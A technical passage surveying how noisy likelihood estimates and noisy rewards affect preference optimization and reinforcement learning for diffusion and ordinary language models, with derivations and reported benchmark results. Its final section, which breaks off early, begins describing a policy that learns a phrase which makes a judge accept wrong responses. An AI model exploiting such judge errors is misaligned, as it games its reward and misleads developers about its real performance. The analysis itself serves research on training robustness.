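$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(s+U)\big] \approx -\log\sigma(s) + \tfrac12\, v\,\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

The gap is $v/8$ at a score of 0 and about $0.05v$ at a score of 2. Averaging several ELBO estimates *before* computing the loss reduces $v$ and therefore the gap. In the first version of *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that using more pairs per training step divides the variance of the loss by the number of pairs but leaves this bias unchanged.

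The policy's parameters affect both $s$ and $v$, so training can also lower the loss by making the likelihood estimates less variable. At a score of 0, reducing $v$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the expected loss by about 0.06, as much as raising the score by 0.125. The loss therefore favors responses whose estimated likelihood hardly depends on the mask, a property the annotators never judged.

### Margins that come out too large

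Noise in the score also changes the reward difference, or margin, that the policy learns. Suppose the first response wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the policy's true margin is $m$, and each estimate of it is $m + U$. The expected loss is

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(m+U)] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\sigma(-m-U)].$$

Its derivative with respect to $m$, with the noise distribution held fixed, is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(m+U)] - p$. At the minimum, the *average* of the noisy probabilities therefore equals $p$. Noise pulls that average towards 50%, so $m$ has to be larger than the correct log-odds to compensate. With the approximation used earlier for annotators who misjudge reward differences,

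$$m \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p}\,\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}.$$

For a preference of 80%, the correct margin is 1.39, but the fitted margin is about 1.6 with $v = 1$ and 2.2 with $v = 4$. Label noise, by contrast, shrinks the margin. If annotators' perceived reward differences and the policy's scores contain noise with the same distribution, the two errors cancel exactly. Removing only the noise in the scores would then make the margins too small.

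With $\beta = 0.2$, the correct margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds between the two responses by about 1,000, and the inflated one by about 70,000. Raising $\beta$ is a poor remedy, since it also multiplies the noise in the score. Let $V$ be the total variance of the four ELBO estimates, so that $v = \beta^2 V$. The log-odds then change by

$$\frac{m}{\beta} \approx \log\frac{p}{1-p}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\beta^2} + \frac{\pi V}{8}}.$$

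With $V = 100$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the square root is 8.0, compared with 5 without noise. No value of $\beta$ brings it below 6.3 at this $V$.

These results are derived from the loss, and the experiments below do not test them directly. They describe where training would end up if each pair had many comparisons and training ran for enough steps. With one label per pair, memorization can increase margins even when the score has no noise.

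### Reducing the noise in LLaDA 1.5

In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this noise in LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. They proved that the average absolute error in a pair's loss is at most $\sqrt v$ and that the variance of the loss is at most $4v$. Reducing $v$ therefore limits both the error and the variance, but the bias can be much smaller than $\sqrt v$. When $v = 0.01$, for example, $\sqrt v$ is 0.1, while the Jensen gap is at most about 0.001.

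Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization, lowers $v$ in three ways. It averages eight estimates for each ELBO. It draws a new masking level for each estimate instead of trying several masks at one level, because estimates at the same level share that level's error. It uses the same levels and masks for the policy and the reference model. If two estimates each have variance $V_1$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance $2V_1(1-\rho)$, so a high correlation removes most of the noise.

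The table shows how the results changed when Zhu and colleagues varied these choices. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval contains programming tasks, and Arena-Hard contains open-ended requests, for which an AI judge scores the responses.

| Masking levels × masks per level | Shared with reference | Score variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
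| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Sharing the masks cut the variance by a factor of about 1,000, which implies a correlation of about 0.999. Zhu and colleagues also report correlations above 0.999 throughout training, but they computed them across 128 different examples. Long responses have low ELBOs under both models, so these correlations would probably be high even without shared masks.

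The variance figures are rough. Using four estimates instead of one should divide the variance by four, but the measured variance fell by a factor of 20. The measured variance of the loss is also much smaller than it would be if every pair had a score variance of 2.2, so a few very noisy pairs may account for most of that average.

More surprisingly, the thousandfold increase in variance did little harm. Without shared masks, accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.2 on HumanEval, but the Arena-Hard score rose by 1.7. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent masks may expose the model to more varied data. The DPO loss may also have limited the harm, because it gives each pair's update a weight of $\sigma(-\hat s)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. Extreme noise pushes this weight close to 0 or 1 almost at random, but about half the updates still move the policy towards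 the preferred response. The gradient variance, measured in one layer, rose only from 2.5 to 10.6. Training lasted only one pass over the data, and inflated margins would take longer to develop.

LLaDA 1.5, trained with the full method on 350,000 preference pairs, outperformed LLaDA on all nine benchmarks. Ordinary DPO with one estimate per ELBO and no sharing outperformed LLaDA on only five.

| Benchmark | LLaDA | Ordinary DPO | LLaDA 1.5 |
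|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6 | 80.7 | 83.3 |
| HumanEval | 49.4 | 48.2 | 52.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62.2 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 10.0 | 11.9 | 14.3 |

Zhu and colleagues repeated the full method with three random seeds on six of the benchmarks. The gains on GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval were clearly larger than the variation between runs, but the gains on GPQA and MBPP were not. On a public dataset of 10,000 mathematics pairs, the method raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it by 1.5. Using eight estimates per ELBO took about eight times as much computation as using one, but less than 0.5% of the computation used in LLaDA's original training.

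### Good and bad responses without pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single responses instead of comparisons between responses. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang et al., 2025) adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method for such data, to diffusion models. The adapted method, ELBO-KTO, subtracts the reference model's estimated ELBO from the policy's, then subtracts the batch average of these differences. The loss for a good response is one minus the logistic function of the scaled result. For a bad response, the sign of the scaled result is reversed before the logistic function is applied.

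Each example needs two ELBO estimates instead of four. The Jensen gap also differs from DPO's, because the logistic function is convex below zero and concave above it. The gap vanishes at zero, and subtracting the batch average keeps most examples near zero. Jindal and colleagues prove that no other constant offset gives the centered scores a lower variance. They also share masks between the policy and the reference model. Sharing masks between responses in a batch could cancel more noise, but they did not try this.

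Training LLaDA with ELBO-KTO on each of two datasets produced adjusted win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% against the original model, as scored by an AI judge.

### The gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood

Averaging over more masks reduces the sampling noise but not the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. Much of this gap cancels in DPO because the score compares the policy with the reference model. If the ELBO is 10 too low for a response under both models, the score is unaffected. The gap causes an error when training changes its size. Suppose training raises the ELBO of a preferred response by 3, and 2 of that comes from a narrower gap. The response's true log-likelihood has risen by only 1, but the loss includes the full 3.

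Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible for well-trained models. Tang, Jiang and colleagues disagree, and also point out that diffusion models usually generate text with shortcuts, such as working in blocks or masking uncertain tokens again. These shortcuts change the probability of generating a given response, so even an exact likelihood under the trained model would not match it.

### Noise in importance ratios

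The DPO loss limits the damage from noise because no pair can have a weight above 1. Reinforcement learning often lacks such a limit. GRPO reuses responses from an earlier version of the policy and weights each one by its importance ratio, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the earlier one. For a diffusion model, the estimated ratio is the exponential of the difference between two ELBO estimates.

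If that difference has normally distributed noise $U$ with mean zero and variance $v$, the noise multiplies the ratio by $\exp(U)$. To find the average, multiply the normal density by $\exp(u)$ and complete the square:

$$u - \frac{u^2}{2v} = \frac v2 - \frac{(u-v)^2}{2v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[e^U] = e^{v/2}.$$

The average ratio is 1.65 when $v = 1$ and 7.4 when $v = 4$. The median stays at 1, so most ratios look reasonable and a few huge ones raise the average.

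The logarithm of an importance ratio is also noisier than a DPO score, because DPO multiplies the log-likelihoods by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$ and independent errors of equal size, the log ratio has 12.5 times the noise variance of the DPO score.

If $v$ were the same for every response, a developer could correct the average by dividing each ratio by $\exp(v/2)$. This would not make the ratios less unequal. A common measure of how much usable data remains is the effective sample size, which for weights $w$ is a share

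$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[w])^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = \frac{e^{v}}{e^{2v}} = e^{-v}$$

of the actual sample when the true ratios are all 1. It falls to half at $v = 0.69$ and to 1.8% at $v = 4$, where 1,000 responses are worth about 18. Dividing all the weights by a constant leaves this share unchanged.

### How noisy ratios can make training collapse

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of a diffusion language model with GRPO. The reward collapsed after about 300 steps, and some individual responses had estimated importance ratios of around 100,000.

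GRPO clips a large ratio only if the response's advantage $A$ is positive. The advantage is positive when the response's reward is above the group's average and negative when it is below. GRPO uses the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\text{clip}(\rho)A$, where $\rho$ is the ratio and the clip keeps it close to 1, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. With $\rho = 100$, the smaller value is 1.2 if $A = 1$, but it is −100 if $A = -1$, because the clip has no effect when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large.

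This rule makes sense when the ratios are exact. A ratio of 100 for a bad response then means that the policy has become far more likely to write it, so a large correction is appropriate. When the ratios are estimated, noise can produce an enormous update against one bad response even if the policy has not changed.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this starts a feedback loop in which a huge update moves the policy away from the version that generated the responses, making later ratios more extreme and further huge updates more likely. Their theorem shows only that a lower bound on the probability of a huge update does not fall as the policy drifts, which does not prove that the probability itself rises.

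Their method, StableDRL, clips the ratios of good and bad responses alike and divides by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the number of responses. The default cap is 6. Suppose the true ratios of four responses are all 1, but the estimates are 0.5, 1, 2 and 400, and the last response is bad. One-sided clipping leaves its weight at $400/4 = 100$. Clipping at 6 reduces this to 1.5, and dividing by the sum of the clipped ratios, 9.5, reduces it to 0.63. The correct weight is 0.25, so the noisy response still has too much influence, but the update can no longer be larger than the largest single-response gradient.

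Both changes discard some information. If the policy really has become 50 times more likely to write a bad response, the cap slows the correction. Self-normalization removes information about how much the probability of the whole group has changed. If the policy has become ten times less likely to write each of the four responses, exact ratios would shrink the update tenfold, but the self-normalized update stays at full size.

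Zhong and colleagues found that training needed both the cap and self-normalization. Without the cap, one extreme ratio dominated the weighted average and training failed quickly. Without self-normalization, update sizes fluctuated and the reward eventually collapsed. Training was stable with caps of about 2 and 6 but collapsed with caps of about 100 and 1,000. With both, StableDRL trained for more than 1,000 steps.

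A stress test supports the idea that noisy ratios contribute to collapse. When Zhong and colleagues artificially increased the variance of the ratios, a GRPO-style method called ESPO collapsed immediately instead of late in training, while StableDRL lost only a little reward. But noisy ratios cannot be the only cause. A method called SPG, which uses no ratios, collapsed with and without the extra noise, and so did plain policy-gradient training with every ratio set to 1. They attribute SPG's failure to treating old responses as if the current policy had generated them.

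### Avoiding the ratio or estimating it better

*wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) avoids ratios by training on a weighted sum of log-likelihoods, with larger weights for higher-reward responses. The method has to estimate only the current policy's likelihood, which enters the objective linearly, so noise in the estimate averages out without a Jensen gap. The gap between the ELBO and the true likelihood remains.

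The weights grow exponentially with the advantage, so bad responses would contribute almost nothing. wd1 therefore adds a separate penalty for them, but Tang, Jiang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on wd1, warn that this penalty can make training unstable. The original paper reports accuracy gains of up to 59% over diffu-GRPO, an earlier method that estimates token probabilities in a single step. In later tests on another diffusion model, Dream-7B, wd1 averaged 36.3% on Countdown, a number puzzle, compared with 30.8% for diffu-GRPO, but 33.0% on Sudoku, compared with 61.7%.

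Group diffusion policy optimization keeps the importance ratio and reduces the noise in the ELBO. In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the sources of variance on 1,000 texts and found that most of it came from choosing the masking level at random. The loss changes smoothly with the masking level, so they replaced the random levels with two or three fixed ones chosen by Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration.

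In the 20-token example, the smooth curve averages −18.5. A single random level can give anything from −11 to −28, but averaging the curve at levels 0.21 and 0.79 also gives −18.5. The choice of which tokens to mask still adds noise. Fixed levels also introduce a systematic integration error, which is small for smooth curves. On Countdown, more accurate estimators led to better policies, and three fixed levels beat random sampling even when random sampling used more evaluations.

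GDSD, the method of Tang, Jiang and colleagues, masks tokens in a response and compares their log-probability under the current and earlier policies, using the same mask for both. A squared-error loss pushes the difference towards a multiple of the response's advantage. If the target is 0.5, the policy should make the hidden tokens about 1.65 times as probable as before. The method uses neither ELBOs nor importance ratios. An optional step centers the model's outputs to keep their scale from drifting.

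The table shows accuracy on LLaDA, averaged over three response lengths. MATH500 contains harder mathematics problems than GSM8K.

| Method | Reported by | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Zhong and colleagues | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| wd1 | Zhong and colleagues | 79.7 | 35.8 | 50.6 | 29.2 |
| Group diffusion policy optimization | Rojas and colleagues | 82.1 | 38.1 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
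| ESPO | Zhong and colleagues | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| StableDRL | Zhong and colleagues | 84.2 | 41.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
| GDSD without centering | Tang, Jiang and colleagues | 85.4 | 40.6 | 83.1 | 89.4 |
| GDSD with centering | Tang, Jiang and colleagues | 84.0 | 40.1 | 80.4 | 91.0 |

The papers used different training and test procedures, so small differences between their results mean little. For example, Tang, Jiang and colleagues report 53.9% for wd1 on Sudoku instead of 29.2%. Rojas and colleagues also trained their model on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

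Tang, Jiang and colleagues see GDSD's results as evidence that bias from the ELBO harms training. On Dream-7B, GDSD with centering averaged 91.4% on Sudoku, compared with 71.8% for ESPO. But GDSD removes noisy ratios along with the ELBO, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the bias from that of the noise. StableDRL still uses ELBO-based ratios and does about as well as GDSD on LLaDA, which suggests that controlling the noise may be enough on these tasks.

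Experiments with image generators also suggest that the ELBO can work well. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, compared several losses and likelihood estimators on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The estimator mattered more than the loss, and training was faster and reached better results with ELBO-based estimators than with estimators based on the steps of the generation process. They also removed clipping and found almost no effect on final performance. However, their model generates continuous images instead of discrete tokens, so clipping may still be necessary for language models.

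### Ordinary language models

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary language models, although they can compute likelihoods directly. Developers usually generate responses with fast inference software and compute gradients with separate training software. These programs round numbers and order calculations differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical model weights. According to *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the most likely token sometimes differs between them.

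Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe the disagreement as a shift $\delta$ in a token's log-odds. If the training software gives the token a probability of $p$, the ratio that corrects the mismatch is

$$p + (1-p)\,e^{\delta}.$$

A shift of 1 gives a ratio of 1.86 for a token with 50% probability, but only 1.02 for one with 99% probability. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of the shift hardly depends on the token's probability.

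In a conventional model, the shifts stayed close to zero. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, occasionally had large shifts, partly because the two programs used different parts for the same token. In one such model after training, the average of $\exp(\delta)$ was 7.1 and the average of its square was 9.2 million. Using the exact ratios would have removed the bias in each token's probability but raised the theoretical limit on the gradient's error to more than 20 times its value without correction.

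Developers therefore cap the ratio and accept some bias. A fixed cap mainly affects low-probability tokens, since the same shift moves their ratios further. Yu and colleagues instead use a cap of $1 + c(1-p)$, which limits the underlying shift equally for all tokens. With $c = 1$, the cap is 1.5 for a token with 50% probability and 1.01 for one with 99%. On three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks among the methods they tested.

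A correction can also lower accuracy. In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 66.2% with plain GRPO and 65.3% when they ignored tokens with extreme ratios. Their own method reached 67.5% by adding small random disturbances inside the network during training, which makes the policy less sensitive to numerical differences.

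The right correction depends on the cause of the mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish numerical differences, which stay about the same during training, from policy lag, which arises when the inference software keeps using old weights. Lag can compound, because a biased update moves the policy further from the old weights, which distorts the next update.

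They compared capped importance ratios with score centering, which subtracts the average gradient under the inference software's probabilities from each token's gradient. The table shows accuracy on Countdown after 40 training steps with Qwen3-0.6B. Training without a deliberate mismatch reached 46.5%.

| Correction | Low-precision inference | Outdated weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
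| Capped ratios | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering was enough to correct for the numerical differences, but when the weights were outdated, a large loss remained even with both corrections. In a larger 1.7-billion-parameter model, capped ratios began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half. Li and colleagues therefore recommend copying the current weights to the inference software whenever this happens.

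## Noisy rewards in policy-gradient training

Noisy rewards can make training go wrong even when the likelihoods are exact. Some noise only slows learning, but with other noise the policy learns to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly rewards.

### Fresh noise around the true reward

The plain policy gradient, called REINFORCE, samples a response $y$ and finds the change in parameters, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$, that makes the response more probable. It then multiplies this change by the reward. Suppose the pipeline records $r+U$ instead of the true reward $r$, where $U$ is fresh noise with mean zero and variance $v$, independent of the response. The average update is

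$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r+U)\,\nabla\log\pi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi\big] + \mathbb{E}[U]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

Reward noise enters the policy gradient linearly, so it creates no Jensen gap, but it does make individual updates more variable. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that the added variance is at most proportional to $v/K$ when the update averages over $K$ sampled responses.

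A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few accurate rewards or many cheap, noisy ones. If a reward costs $c$ and has noise variance $v(c)$, the budget buys a number of rewards proportional to $1/c$, so the variance that reward noise adds to the update is proportional to $c\,v(c)$. Averaging two independent ratings per response doubles $c$ and halves $v$, so the product stays the same. If generating responses is cheap, rating twice as many responses once each is slightly better, because the larger sample also reduces the ordinary randomness of the update.

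Errors that depend on the response do not average out. If a judge adds an error $b(y)$ to the reward for each response $y$, the update also pushes the policy towards responses with a high $b$, no matter how many samples it uses.

Fresh noise harms GRPO more than REINFORCE because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which noise increases. If the true rewards in a large group have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1, GRPO divides by 1.41 instead of 1, and the learning signal shrinks to 71% of its noise-free size.

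### Right-or-wrong verdicts

A verifier that outputs 0 or 1 can only err by flipping its verdict, so, as with preference labels, its noise is not independent and additive. Let $f_p$ be the false-positive rate and $f_n$ the false-negative rate, and assume for now that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. A correct response earns $1-f_n$ on average and an incorrect one earns $f_p$. The difference is the retained signal,

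$$J = 1 - f_p - f_n.$$

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant $f_p$, so the average update is $J$ times the update with clean rewards. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$, then $J = 1-2\varepsilon$, the same factor that appeared with flipped preference labels.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a second factor. If the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the verifier accepts a share $q = f_p + Jp$ of its responses. In a large group, the learning signal relative to a clean verifier's is

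$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The table uses $f_p = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.3$, so $J = 0.6$. The last column repeats the calculation for groups of eight responses.

| Success rate | Acceptance rate | Relative signal, large groups | Relative signal, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

Noise therefore shifts training effort away from very hard and very easy prompts and towards those in between. The shift is smaller in groups of eight because, even with a clean verifier, the model learns little from very hard or very easy prompts. At a success rate of 0.05, all eight responses are wrong 66% of the time, and GRPO makes no update from a group whose rewards are all the same.

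The balance between the two error rates also matters, because false positives do more harm on hard prompts and false negatives do more harm on easy ones. With only false negatives ($f_n = 0.4$), the relative signal in a large group is 0.77 at a success rate of 0.05 and 0.26 at 0.95. With only false positives at the same rate, these two values swap.

False positives also produce updates on prompts that the policy cannot solve. If $f_p = 0.1$, the verifier accepts at least one response in 57% of groups of eight wrong responses. When it accepts exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of 2.6, the same as a single correct response would get among seven wrong ones. These updates favor no particular wrong answer on average, but they add variance.

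### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this factor to model a whole training run. In their model, the success rate on a prompt changes at a speed proportional to

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Whether the policy improves depends only on the sign of $J$. If $J$ is positive, the policy approaches perfect accuracy, and noise affects only how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, accuracy stays the same on average, and if $J$ is negative, accuracy falls.

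An experiment tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs, each making two passes through the data.

| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
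| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the theory, but the collapse at $J = -0.1$ is much faster than such a small $J$ would suggest. Rad and colleagues note that the training software also gave zero reward to responses over the length limit, which may have pushed $J$ lower.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues' formulas for late training predict the opposite, although they see the result as support for those formulas. The normalization factor explains the result better. With a 13% success rate and groups of eight, the relative signal is 0.33 with only false negatives and 0.27 with only false positives.

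Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not run long enough to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. Their model suggests that catching up could take a very long time. Late in training, the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps if there are no false negatives, but only to $1/t$ if there are some. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many steps with false negatives, compared with 10 times as many without them.

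*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the gap, using two small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. The gap persisted even with many more responses per prompt. However, extra responses mainly reduce sampling noise and leave $J$ unchanged, so the result does not show whether the gap would persist after many more training steps.

A KL penalty can make the final result worse even with unlimited training. After normalization, the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by $J/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. By the formula for the best policy, training settles where

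$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

with $p_{\text{ref}}$ the starting policy's success rate. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that for a fixed $\beta$ this success rate is always lower with noise than without. Starting from 20% with $\beta = 1$, a clean verifier leads to 68%, and one with $f_p = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.3$ leads to 46%.

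The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with $\beta = 0.01$, where the formula gives a success rate above 99.9% even at $J = 0.1$. In their experiments, random flips still lowered performance by up to 30.7 percentage points, so the KL penalty cannot explain most of that loss. Limited training is a more likely cause.

### Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues propose to estimate the two error rates and undo their effect in three steps.

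1. Set aside 20% of the training data, alter half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and run the reward model on all of them. The share of wrong answers it accepts estimates $f_p$, and the share of correct answers it rejects estimates $f_n$.
2. Replace each verdict $\tilde r$ by $(\tilde r - f_p)/J$. With $f_p = 0.1$ and $f_n = 0.3$, an accepted response gets 1.5 and a rejected one gets −0.17. Correct responses then average $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 = 1$, and incorrect ones average 0.
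3. Subtract the group's average, then either skip the division by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what it would be with a clean verifier.

The third step is necessary because standardizing the rewards would undo the second. The GRPO variant Dr. GRPO already skips the division by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, the researchers estimate the clean variance by subtracting the expected contribution of verifier errors from the variance of the debiased rewards.

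This estimate is unreliable in small groups, and the experiments used five responses per prompt. If the verifier accepts four of them, the estimated variance in the example is −0.08. The method then has to substitute a small positive number, which determines how much the prompt counts.

The table shows results for Dr. GRPO with existing reward models, whose scores the researchers converted to verdicts. APPS contains programming problems.

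| Task | Trained model | $f_p$ | $f_n$ | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.22 | 0.32 | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 | 0.39 | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| APPS | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| APPS | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.53 | 0.23 | 8.6% | 8.7% |

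The largest gain is 6.7 percentage points, but each result comes from a single random seed. The researchers also tested ordinary GRPO with debiased rewards but no variance adjustment. Standardization cancels the debiasing, so this method is practically identical to uncorrected GRPO, yet the two differed by up to 3.7 points. The researchers interpret the drop as evidence that the variance adjustment is necessary, but it probably reflects variation between runs. Still, the full correction came out ahead in all 25 comparisons in the main text, so it probably does help.

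It is less clear why this helps. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average removes $f_p$ from the debiased reward, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. If all prompts share a single pair of error rates, this has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ and the learning rate by $1/J$. The AdamW optimizer largely cancels changes in the overall size of the gradient, so the main remaining effect is a weaker KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same $\beta$ and learning rate throughout, so their experiments do not show whether tuning these would work equally well.

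The main experiments also left out GRPO's usual clipping of importance ratios. In a shorter test with synthetic noise, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of uncorrected training by about 6 points, and the correction added another 4 to 8.

This simple rescaling tolerates moderate errors in the estimated rates. Underestimating $J$ by 20% makes the advantages 25% too large, whereas with flipped preference labels, assuming slightly too high a flip rate could make the reward difference grow without bound. The altered answers in step 1 are a weak point, though, because a reward model may catch a changed number more easily than a policy's own plausible mistake.

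### Backward and forward corrections

Replacing the verdict with $(\tilde r - f_p)/J$ is called a *backward* correction. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a *forward* correction, which keeps the verdict unchanged and reweights the updates so that their average points in the same direction as it would without noise.

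Weights of $f_n$ for accepted responses and $-(1-f_n)$ for rejected ones do this. A correct response then has an average weight of $(1-f_n)f_n - f_n(1-f_n) = 0$, and an incorrect response has an average weight of $f_p f_n - (1-f_p)(1-f_n) = -J$. On average, the update only moves the policy away from incorrect responses, and it equals $J$ times the clean update.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate and avoids dividing by $J$. In the backward correction, that division multiplies the variance of the rewards by $1/J^2$, which is 25 at $J = 0.2$. Cai and colleagues found that both corrections beat uncorrected training, and that the forward correction converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

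The two sets of weights differ only by an additive constant and a factor of $J$, so if a developer then subtracts the group average, both give the same advantages as the raw verdicts, up to scale. Gupta and Joshi point out that a developer must apply the correction after group normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that when artificial false negatives depended on the answer's format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Such small gains are plausible because the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a standard mathematics test and accepted no wrong ones,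 so $J$ was already 0.90.

### Why experiments on random errors disagree

Some papers on verifier noise describe imperfect verifiers as good enough, while others describe noisy data as destructive. Gupta and Joshi's survey resolves much of this apparent conflict by separating random errors from errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

Policies can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. When they reversed 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay.

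The effect of verdict errors also depends on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. In *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, whereas reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Unsolvable prompts may explain the difference. When all eight responses in a group are wrong, reversing one verdict creates an update, but reversing all eight leaves their rewards equal, so GRPO still makes no update.

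Even meaningless rewards sometimes seem to improve a model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Llama models gained little or got worse. This may be partly because Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each problem, and it reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the result weakens much of the evidence on noise, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

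### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Suppose a certain phrase always makes a judge accept a response, and the policy uses it in 1% of its responses, all of them wrong. Of the other 99%, 30% are correct. If the judge makes no other errors, its false-positive rate is only 1.4% and $J$ is 0.99, so the judge looks excellent.

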